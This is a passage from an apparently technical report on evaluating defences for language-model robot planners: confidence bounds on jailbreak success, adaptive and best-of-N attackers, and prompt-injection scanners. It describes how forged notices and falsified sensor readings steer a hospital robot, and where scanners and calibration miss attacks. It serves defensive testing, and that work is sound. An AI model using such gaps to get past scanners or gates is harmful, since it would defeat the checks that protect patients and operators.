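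The bound $3/n$ is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is $1-0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$, and authors do not always state which they used. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives an exact upper bound of 3.6% for a condition with no successes, which matches the two-sided formula for 100 trials. The one-sided bound would be 3.0%. The study also warns about bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results. Resampling a hundred failed attacks always gives a hundred failed attacks, so the interval shrinks to exactly zero and wrongly suggests that the attack can never succeed.

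### Fifty-eight successes from two texts

Dorzhiev ran 19 reworded attacks against a filter, 30 times each. The planner did what the attacker wanted in 58 of the 570 runs, or 10.2%, with a Wilson interval of 8.0% to 12.9%. One text produced 30 of the successes, another produced 28, and the other 17 never succeeded. Repeating a text 30 times showed how reliably that text worked but almost nothing about the next one an attacker might write, so the Wilson interval is too narrow for new attacks. Counted by text, the result is 2 of 19, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 1% to 33%.

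Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss of information. If every text contributes $m$ runs, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between texts rather than within them, the effective number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Dorzhiev's counts give a $\rho$ of about 0.96, so the 570 runs carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Even the interval from 1% to 33% understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 19 texts as a random sample of what attackers write. Dorzhiev wrote the texts to cover five categories, and nobody knows how often real attackers would use each one.

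RIPA's main results include a starker case, in which Llama-3-8B resisted the open override in all 100 trials but always obeyed the other two wordings. For the open override, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 3.0% on the attack success rate. Because randomness was set to zero, repeating the same prompt 100 times gave little more information than a single trial. The bound is correct for the text that Dorzhiev tested, but it doesn't describe how the model responds to overrides in general.

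The 109 rejections have the same weakness. They fall into only five categories of attack, with 17 to 29 proposals in each, and the gate is a deterministic program that will tend to treat similar actions alike. At the extreme, if the gate always treats every proposal in a category the same way, the evidence amounts to five trials with no failures, and the upper bound is 45% rather than 2.7%. The appropriate bound is probably somewhere in between, but the published counts are not enough to determine where. In a sixth category, the attacker tries to get the robot to use a capability that the mission does not include. These attacks never got past either planner, so the live runs provide no evidence of how the gate would respond to them.

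A single pooled rate also hides differences between situations. In the kitchen tests by Nagaraja and colleagues, for example, the same notice worked much better during one task than during another. *CUBICS* (2026), which deals with machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, replaces a single global failure probability with a separate probability for each situation. Separate probabilities describe the risk more accurately, but they require a lot of testing because every situation needs its own clean trials. A bound of one in a thousand in each of ten situations requires about 30,000 clean trials in total.

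### Thirty tries at 2.3%

If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has an independent 2.3% chance of success, an attacker has a 21% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about 50% in 30 and 90% in 100. Observing no successes in 109 trials gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the success rate, so those trials cannot rule out a gate that an attacker with 30 independent tries would beat about half the time. Even at a 0.1% success rate, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after about 700 attempts.

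Published rates often include the effect of repeated attempts without making it obvious. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. For the first method, a request counted as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second method had only one response per request. A request that gets a harmful answer only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier comparison scored 88%, although a different judge graded it.

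*The Great Pretender* (2026) analyses the opposite rule, under which a request counts as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed. That probability is $p^k$, which falls as $k$ grows. Both rules are useful in robotics. An attacker who wants a mug smashed needs only one success, but one who wants the robot to travel all the way to Station 103 may need the planner to follow the notice in several consecutive cycles. At 61% per cycle, the probability of five successes in a row is only 8%.

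The formula for at least one success also assumes that attempts are independent. Repeats of one text often are not, since a planner may resist the same wording every time. If success rates differ between texts, the average rate is the right one to put into the formula for an attacker who tries a new text each time, but it overstates the danger from one who keeps repeating the same text. An attacker working through Dorzhiev's list of 19 texts would reach one that works by the eighteenth at the latest, so the same data support both a 10.2% success rate per run and near-certain success for an attacker who keeps going down the list.

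### An attacker who learns from the responses

All the calculations so far need a distribution of attacks that stays fixed while the tester draws from it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that text $x$ succeeds and $D$ the distribution behind the test set. The test then estimates the average

$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,].$$

An adaptive attacker moves towards the texts with the largest $p(x)$, and a bound on the average of $p(x)$ does not limit its maximum. Suppose there are a million possible notices, of which a thousand always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is one in a thousand, and 3,000 randomly chosen notices would all fail about 5% of the time. An attacker who can tell from the robot's behaviour that a notice nearly worked doesn't have to search at random. After finding one of the thousand, the attacker can reuse it and succeed every time.

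*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) measured how large this gap can be. It used AgentDojo, the benchmark for software agents, to test two defences that change the wording or layout of the prompt. Success rates were as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks, but rose above 95% for both defences with an automated search that adapted to each one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The search could instead use earlier replies to improve later attempts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that replies reveal where a defence holds and where it fails, which is information that isn't available when a prompt is written in advance.

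A tester can recover a valid bound by counting a whole campaign as one trial, with the same attacking program, a fixed number of rounds and a fresh start each time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, gives its adaptive attacker up to ten rounds of queries against the defended agent. Sixty independent campaigns without a success would give an upper bound of 4.9% on the success rate per campaign. That bound applies only to the attacker and number of rounds tested, because a cleverer attacker or a longer campaign could succeed more often.

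The same benchmark includes attackers who perfect their pages against one agent and then use them on another without querying it first. An attacker can do the same with a robot by buying the model the hospital uses and rehearsing at home for as long as they like, in which case the hospital's logs will contain only one attempt.

An adaptive attack can succeed less often than fixed templates. Chepuri and Srivastava tested both. Switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the number of unauthorised proposals from 11 to 12 out of 60 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but lowered it from 50 to 36 for Qwen2.5 7B. A second copy of the same small model wrote the attacks, so the drop may reflect a weak attacker more than a robust planner. A real attacker would also keep the fixed templates and use whichever method worked better, so the estimate for Qwen should be at least 83%, the rate with fixed templates.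 Against Claude, the adaptive attacks succeeded in two categories where the fixed templates never had, which the averages do not show.

### Extrapolating to more attempts

Some newer methods try to predict what happens beyond the size of the test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in $N$ attempts from a much smaller number $n$. They give each request $i$ its own success probability $\theta_i$ and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$ this leads to

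$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Their preferred version starts from the rate observed at $n$ attempts and needs only the fitted value $\hat\alpha$:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.4\times 10^{-0.3}$, or 80%.

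The simpler approach estimates each $\theta_i$ as the share of test attempts that succeeded and puts it into $1-(1-\theta_i)^N$. If a request never succeeded in the test, this approach predicts that it never will. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000. In tests on 159 requests with three attack methods and two models, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler approach was off by 12.04 points and underestimated the risk in nearly every case. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks by single attempts can mislead.

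The formula's weak point is the Beta distribution, which puts no weight on a probability of exactly zero and so implies that every request eventually succeeds. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, many requests never succeeded in 100 draws while others succeeded on almost every one, and no single Beta curve fits both groups. Adding a separate group of requests with zero probability of success did not fully correct the fit. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes the clean power law reported in earlier studies of repeated attempts, and attributes part of the pattern to their small datasets. In RIPA, most pairings of model and wording likewise had success rates of exactly 0% or 100%. For a planner with results like these, this kind of extrapolation is of little use, and the time would be better spent testing more wordings.

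### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries instead of across repeated attempts. They estimate, for each query in a test set, the probability $p$ that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, which may be tiny. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood, describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues transform each probability into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ falls along a straight line, $a\psi+b$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to one in $n$ gives the score to expect from the worst of $n$ queries:

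$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Suppose the worst notice in 100 works 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 works 1% of the time. In this model, each tenfold increase in the number of notices multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor, here two thirds. The worst notice in 10,000 should then work about 4.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. Trying a thousand notices once each and seeing no successes would not have revealed this trend.

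Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with test sets of up to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of up to 90,000. The forecast of the worst query's probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. An error of a factor of ten is acceptable when deciding whether to investigate further, but too large for a number in a safety claim. The method also requires the deployment queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues state that they studied attackers who do not adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the approach from language models to other agents, training them so that their highest risk scores can be forecast more accurately.

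All this depends on measuring small probabilities cheaply. With a true probability of one in 10,000, 500 ordinary runs would show nothing 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports useful estimates at about that level from 500 samples by importance sampling. The method draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which the behaviour is common, and weights each response by how much less likely the real model was to produce it. If $\pi$ is the real model, $q$ the unsafe one and $B(o)$ equals 1 when output $o$ is harmful, the estimate from $m$ samples is

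$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} B(o_j)\,\frac{\pi(o_j)}{q(o_j)}.$$

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how this method can fail. If the real model misbehaves in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the few samples that show it get very large weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. The method also needs an unsafe copy of the planner and the probabilities of its outputs. The planner's developer can get both, but a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually cannot.

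For a robot, an unsafe event may develop over a whole mission. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) groups a household robot's states into a few symbolic situations, counts how often one follows another, and calculates the chance that a run reaches an unsafe one. In the paper's example, the robot went from being in the kitchen with the stove off to having it on in 31 of 184 observed transitions. The paper also analyses how many transitions are needed for the learned probabilities to be approximately right with high confidence. This number grows quickly as the required precision increases. The 95% Wilson interval for 31 of 184 runs from 12% to 23%, and by Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one such probability to within a percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 observations. The counts also describe how the robot behaved during data collection, so an attack that changes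 the planner's behaviour changes the probabilities.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets how cautious a robot should be with a planner's output, without changing the planner. *CoFineLLM* (2025) applies it to a language model that chooses from a list of actions at each step and assigns a confidence to each one. The tester collects missions together with their correct plans. Each mission's score is one minus the lowest confidence that the planner assigned to a correct action at any step, so a high score means that a correct action received low confidence at some step. The tester then sets $\hat q$ to the value that a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores do not exceed. During operation, the robot keeps every action whose confidence is above $1-\hat q$. It can act when one action remains and ask an operator when several do.

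For a new mission of the same kind, the correct plan stays within these sets with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however poor the planner is. A poor planner produces larger sets and asks for help more often. Small values of $\alpha$ need a lot of data here too, because $n$ calibration missions cannot guarantee a probability of missing the correct plan below $1/(n+1)$. A limit of one in a thousand requires at least 999 missions with known correct plans.

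The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the tester could have drawn. With 100 calibration missions and a target miss rate of 5%, about one set in twenty leaves a real miss rate above 9%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee that holds for the calibration set actually used, except with a small stated probability. The average guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution, while the stricter one requires them to be independent draws from one distribution. The same paper notes that updating the robots' control policies can void the guarantee, because the new policies change the scores.

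An attacker breaks exchangeability deliberately. Someone who puts up a notice that raises the planner's confidence in the wrong destination has made the next delivery different in kind from the calibration deliveries. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) demonstrates such an attack, exploiting a model's tendency to go along with others. A known repair reweights the calibration data when the mix of inputs changes. It does nothing against this attack because the question stays the same, so every weight equals one.

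Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to all missions taken together, not to any particular subgroup. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every subgroup without assumptions about the data. If an attacker interferes with 2% of deliveries, a 95% guarantee can still hold even if all of those deliveries go to the wrong station.

Calibration cannot supply information that the robot's sensors lack. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm tipped an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model with only camera images estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that went on to cause one. Calibrating the controller's caution against the model's prediction errors made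 the arm safer but also more conservative, because it still could not tell a full bottle from an empty one.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A 95% confidence bound describes how often the method of calculation gives a correct bound over many experiments. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To make that kind of claim, an assessor needs a prior (a distribution of belief about $p$ before the test), and few people could defend a complete one for a language-model planner.

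Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor state only the probability that $p$ lies within certain ranges, and then search all the priors that fit those statements for the one that gives the worst answer. In a simple case, the assessor has prior confidence $\theta$ that $p$ is at most a target $\varepsilon$ and wants to claim that $p$ is at most some larger $b$. After $n$ trials without failure, the worst prior puts $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and everything else just above $b$, so the confidence in the claim is at least

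$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

With a target of one in 10,000, a claim of one in a thousand and 3,000 clean trials, an assessor who began with 50% confidence in the target ends with 94% confidence in the claim. One who began with 10% ends with 62% and needs about 5,700 clean trials in total to reach 95%. The classical bound gives both assessors the same figure, whereas this method shows how the result depends on prior evidence, such as a gate's simple code or a long record elsewhere. People can then debate whether anyone has grounds for starting at 50%.

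Salako and Muhammad stress that this caution is relative. The worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another, and the calculation still assumes independent trials with a constant $p$. In related work, Salako and a co-author found that small departures from independence can change the conclusion considerably. Trials in a clustered test set are far from independent, and $p$ is no longer constant when the attacker adapts, which no choice of prior can correct.

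The quality of the records also limits the estimate. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a proposed manoeuvre or intervenes. In their worked example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records four failures but not their types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A robot's gate makes the same two kinds of mistake, and its needless interventions are hard to identify afterwards because, if the robot stops and nothing bad happens, the stop may have prevented an accident or may have been pointless. To find out, an investigator has to reconstruct what the robot would have done next, so the log has to keep the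 sensor readings from before the stop and the command that the gate refused.

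## Scanners and the attacks they miss

A hospital can try to stop the notice about Station 103 from reaching the planner by putting a scanner between the camera's text recognition and the prompt. The scanner receives only the notice's words, with no information about who printed it or why, and must finish before the next planning cycle.

### How a scanner decides

The simplest scanners use a list of rules to search text for phrases common in known attacks, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and for suspicious formatting, such as a line made to look like a system message. Each match produces a finding, often with a severity, and the scanner blocks the text if the severities cross a threshold. Rules are fast and give the same answer every time, and an engineer can see exactly why a text failed, but they catch only the patterns their authors anticipated.

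A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. One of the simplest in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection detectors, turns a text into a list of numbers $x$, one per word, with rare words counting for more. It combines them with learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$ into a score between 0 and 1,

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},$$

and flags the text if $s$ reaches a threshold $t$. Larger classifiers replace the word counts with a small language model that takes word order into account, but they also end in a score and a threshold. *PIDS-Bench* sets the threshold of its own classifiers to maximise $F_1$, an average of the share of attacks flagged and the share of flags that are correct. The second of those shares depends on how common attacks are in the tuning data. A threshold tuned on a set full of attacks will probably flag far too much in a corridor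 that has hardly any.

A language-model judge is prompted to say whether the text is an attack, and sometimes gives reasons. It can recognise a paraphrased attack that no rule covers. However, it is slower than rules and may give different answers for the same text. Because it is itself a language model, the hostile text it reads may also manipulate it. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a judge weaker than the planner may fail to decode an attack that the planner understands and follows, while an equally powerful judge makes every request slower and more expensive.

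Dorzhiev's filter for RIPA combines rules with a judge. The first stage looks for listed phrases and formatting patterns, and immediately blocks any text that names both delivery zones. A text that trips any other rule goes to the second stage, where a small Llama model judges whether it is safe or malicious. An error at this stage also blocks the text. A text that trips no rule goes to the planner without reaching the judge.

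This filter stopped every attack that used a known pattern. Disguised attacks succeeded in 10.2% of runs, and every success came from the same two of the 19 texts. The first stage passed both texts as clean, so the filter never sent them to the judge. In Dorzhiev's text-by-text list, the judge received five of the 19 texts and classified all five as malicious. The two-zone rule blocked another nine. The remaining five reached the planner, which happened not to follow three of them.

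The filter's miss rate was therefore 5 texts in 19, or 26%, and the 10.2% is the success rate against the filter and the planner together. A hospital with a different planner could not count on it to stop as many of the attacks that the filter misses. Dorzhiev first reported a success rate of 52.6%, because the test used a simplified copy of the first stage instead of the version in the robot's software. Even a small difference between the tested filter and the installed one can evidently change the measured success rate a great deal.

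The weakness is in how the stages are connected. Let $d_1$ be the share of attacks that the rules flag and $d_2$ the share that the judge would block if it received them. If their misses are independent, the two possible arrangements catch

$$d_1 d_2 \quad\text{(judge only the suspects)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-(1-d_1)(1-d_2) \quad\text{(judge everything)}.$$

With $d_1=70\%$ and $d_2=95\%$, judging only the texts the rules flag catches 66.5% of attacks, and judging every text catches 98.5%. False alarms are calculated the same way. If the rules wrongly flag 10% of harmless texts and the judge 5%, judging only flagged texts blocks 0.5% of harmless texts, and judging every text blocks 14.5%.

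Something similar happens with scanners for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that a software agent loads when a task needs them. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) compared several on 556 test cases. SkillSieve, which sends only suspicious skills to a language model, caught 55.4% of the bad skills and flagged 0.6% of the harmless ones. The paper's own scanner, which can run its language-model review even when its rules find nothing, caught 95.9% and flagged 4.2%.

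### Three ways to miss an attack

RIPA's filter checked the two successful attack texts but did not detect them. The filter inspects messages from signs and speech, but range readings enter the prompt by another path, so even a perfect text filter would not have stopped the attacks that used falsified laser scans.

A scanner can also recognise an attack, report it and still let it through. The finding may be too minor to trigger a block, or a later review may dismiss it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six skill scanners and traced their misses through reports and logs. Four of the scanners could use a language model, and when they did, between 64% and 90% of their misses were failures to block something they had already found.

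The most accurate of the six scanners, skill-vetter, let through 177 malicious skills in 2,656 completed scans. It detected the malicious content in 151 of those cases and missed it in 16, and the other ten were labelling errors. In 92 cases it dismissed malicious instructions because the package contained no executable code. A printed notice contains no executable code either, so a scanner that applies the same test could dismiss the kind of attack that matters to a robot.

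Blocking on every finding could catch more attacks, but it would also block many benign skills. One kind of finding that a rule-based scanner rated too low to block appeared in 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones.

All three causes fit into one formula. Let coverage $c$ be the share of attacks that arrive through a channel the scanner reads, and let the detection rate $d$ be the share of those that it blocks. Then

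$$\text{miss rate} = (1-c) + c\,(1-d) = 1-cd.$$

Because $d$ counts only blocks, an attack that the scanner flags but does not block lowers $d$ as much as one it fails to recognize. Suppose that 80% of attacks on the hospital robot arrive as text or speech, which the scanner reads, and that it blocks 90% of those. The miss rate is $0.20 + 0.80\times0.10 = 28\%$, although a test on text and speech alone would report 10%. Raising the detection rate to 99% would reduce the miss rate to 20.8%, while raising coverage to 90% without improving detection would reduce it to 19%.

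The formula treats coverage as fixed, but an attacker can choose which channel to attack. Against an attacker who can falsify range readings and knows the scanner ignores them, coverage is zero, so the miss rate is 100%. The 28% figure assumes a particular mix of attackers, and a hospital has little evidence about the mix it will face.

A hospital cannot measure the miss rate from its logs, because they record only what the scanner flagged. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of servers that supply tools to software agents, checked its scanner by labelling 294 findings and 120 unflagged files by hand, but still concludes that the scanner's detection rate across all the code cannot be known, because nobody knows how many problems the code contains. The same limit applies to texts in a hospital corridor. If staff inspect 300 texts that the scanner passed and find no attack,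 they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of passed texts are hostile. But if only one text in 10,000 is hostile, even a scanner that misses every attack would usually pass that check.

### What the 2026 tests found

Most measurements of scanners concern software agents. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent, with attacks planted in some of its tools, files, web pages and memory. They tested Cisco's mcp-scanner, a rule-based program that inspects a manifest, the list of tools an outside server offers the agent. 2,068 sessions had no such server, so the scanner had nothing to inspect. In sessions it could inspect, it caught 116 of 731 attacks (15.9%). It also flagged 16.3% of 1,140 sessions in which no attack took effect, so a flag carried essentially no information.

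More rules would have helped with only some of the misses. Of the 82 malicious server modifications, 52 changed the server's behavior but not its manifest. If attacks are distributed across the corpus in proportion to sessions, coverage is about 49%, and the miss rate for the whole corpus is $1-0.49\times0.159$, or 92%.

Other scanners did much better, but their results depend heavily on the test. Several tests included NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines rules with an optional language model. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) ran it on 9,740 items without any paid or cloud language model. Yang and colleagues used 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) used 60 pairs, each with a malicious skill and a harmless counterpart, and counted an incomplete scan as a block.

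| Test of SkillSpector | Language model | Attacks caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | No paid or cloud model | 3.3% | Very few |
| Yang and colleagues | None | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | DeepSeek | 98.3% | 53.3% |

A salesperson could truthfully quote any of these catch rates. Adding a language model explains part of the spread, but the 3.3% and 52.0% rates differ by a factor of about sixteen, and neither test used a commercial model. So the set of attacks and the rule for what counts as a block must also matter a great deal.

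*MaliciousSkillBench* found that Cisco's scanner caught 6.4% of malicious items with very few false alarms, while SkillFortify caught 56.6% but flagged 45.1% of the harmless ones. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the built-in scanner of ClawHub, a public skill library, blocked only 7.4% of malicious skills and none of the 591 benign ones. Skill-vetter running on Qwen3.6 had the best balance in those tests, catching 93.0% of malicious skills and blocking 6.3% of benign ones.

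*SkillSecurer* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports that its scanner, running on Claude Sonnet 5, found all 345 planted injections. To succeed, the scanner had to identify the planted change itself. Most evaluations are less strict and can credit a scanner for flagging a malicious skill because of something unrelated. The result puts an upper bound of about 0.9% on the miss rate, provided that the injections are independent and that future attacks resemble them.

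Using several scanners can extend coverage. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and found that their flags barely overlapped, partly because they inspect different things. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, or about 35,600, which is a lot to review by hand.

### What carries over to a robot

Some of these figures apply directly to robots. If a robot's planner is a coding agent that installs skills from a public library, the robot's owner can scan those skills before installation, which is the task the skill tests measure. The scan can be slow because nothing is moving yet.

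The most relevant result for signs and speech comes from one of the collections used by Yang and colleagues, which contains 93 malicious skills whose harmful content is mostly prose. Using rules alone, Cisco's skill scanner caught 7.5% of them and SkillSpector caught 11.8%. Adding the language model Qwen3.6 raised those figures to 96.8% and 64.5%. Text in a corridor is nearly all prose, so a keyword scanner will probably do badly there and a language-model judge much better. The percentages don't transfer, because a skill gives the judge a stated purpose and pages of context, while a notice may be one sentence long.

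Time is a harder constraint on a robot. The language-model scanners in the same tests took between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes per skill. Judging a single notice should be much quicker, but it would still delay a robot that may be planning every few seconds. King and colleagues also trained detectors that caught up to 98.1% of the attacks in their tampered-server sessions, with false alarms in 2.6% of the other sessions. These detectors examine a session after it has ended, when a robot would already have delivered the package.

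A scanner also checks a skill once, while a robot may reread a notice in every cycle. Yang and colleagues ran each language-model scanner three times with Qwen3.6. On one collection of real-world skills, two of the four scanners gave inconsistent verdicts on more than half of the items. If a judge has an independent 90% chance of blocking each reading of a hostile notice, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 readings gets through. Reusing the first verdict for later readings of the same text would prevent this, but a wrong first verdict would also be reused.

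None of these results helps with falsified range readings. Even a scanner that checked them would find nothing suspicious in the wording, which would be an ordinary description of a blocked corridor.

The tests also mostly use fixed attacks. *PIDS-Bench*, for example, gives its attacker no feedback from the detector. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter protocol, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. The protocol is meant for gates, which check actions, but scanners need such a test at least as much.

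### False alarms and rare attacks

Every scanner can catch more attacks by flagging more texts, but this can add many false alarms for few extra catches. Switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised its catch rate from 93.0% to 94.6% and its false-alarm rate from 6.3% to 30.8%. Some judges miss nearly all attacks when adjusted to raise fewer false alarms. A Qwen model that King and colleagues used as a judge caught 73.2% of attacks with 7.3% false alarms. When they required false alarms to stay below 5%, its catch rate fell to 0.7%, because it gave so many sessions identical scores that no threshold could separate them.

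The false-alarm rate matters more when attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of texts is hostile, and the scanner flags a share $d$ of hostile texts and a share $f$ of harmless ones, the probability that a flagged text is an attack is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a hospital's robots read 10,000 texts a day and one is hostile. At skill-vetter's best detection and false-alarm rates, 93.0% and 6.3%, the scanner would usually catch the hostile text but would also raise about 630 false alarms a day, so about one alarm in 680 would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000. Demonstrating a rate that low would take more than 30,000 harmless texts without a false alarm, and Dorzhiev tested 20.

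In a study of public skills that Mecca and colleagues describe, tools flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills, and further checks confirmed 157 as malicious, or 3.7% of those flagged. Investigators can work through such a list over a few weeks, but a robot delivering medicine can't complete its deliveries if it stops for each alarm.

Rules can also raise false alarms when they were written for a different setting. King and colleagues tested their agent sessions against the standard rules of Falco, a security monitor designed mainly for servers. At least one rule fired in every session, harmless or not, because the agent routinely does things that would be suspicious on a server. Yang and colleagues found that scanners often mistook instructions for attacks when they were part of a skill's proper task. Hospital signs that tell people to stop, wait, report to a desk or use another door could cause the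 same mistake.

RIPA's two-zone rule did most of the blocking, but it would also block a legitimate message such as "collect from zone A and deliver to zone B". Dorzhiev's 20 harmless commands each named a single zone, so this problem could not show up in the test.

Better recognition cannot solve the hardest case. A forged notice that Station 101 has closed may match a genuine one word for word, so a scanner that reads only the text must treat them alike. Telling them apart requires checking whether someone with authority changed the destination. Similarly, Gao and colleagues point out that a check of a skill package alone cannot establish whether sending a file is harmful, because that depends on the task and on what is in the file.

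### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form and a badly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the user's data separately from the command so that the database never treats the data as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

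According to The Record, the UK's NCSC calls prompt injection "a residual risk" that no product or appliance can fully remove and that has to be managed through design, construction and operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency advises focusing on reducing the impact of attacks.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the agent in its Atlas browser two weeks later. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". VentureBeat reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that even sophisticated defences cannot give deterministic guarantees. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for working attacks so that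 engineers can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes the company as expecting this cycle to keep reducing real-world risk.

The two positions are compatible. The NCSC's argument rules out a guarantee, but the rate of successful attacks can fall a long way without reaching zero. OpenAI's comparison with scams is fair, since spam filters are useful even though some fraud gets through. Browser updates may be a slightly optimistic model for robots, however, because a hospital may be slow to update a machine whose safety it has already assessed.

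The argument for keeping scanners is that they stop known attacks. RIPA's filter blocked every known pattern, including wordings that had worked in all 100 runs against some planners. An attacker then has to find a new wording, and each failed attempt on the hospital's own robots can leave a record for staff to investigate. Red Hat compares such filters to web application firewalls, which provide a safety net against known attacks but do not make an insecure application secure.

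ClawHub's scanner caught only 7.4% of malicious skills, but it is still worth running because it took a twentieth of a second per skill and raised no false alarms. Treating a pass as clearance is dangerous, however. RIPA's first stage did this when it sent texts it had not recognised straight to the planner. A safer design would treat such texts as unverified and give them no authority to change the robot's destination.

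## Gates that check each proposed action against a policy

If a gate's policy allows a delivery only to Station 101, the gate rejects a delivery to Station 103 without having to work out whether the notice about Station 103 is genuine. The hard part is writing a policy, whether by hand or automatically, that suits both the robot's surroundings and the current job.

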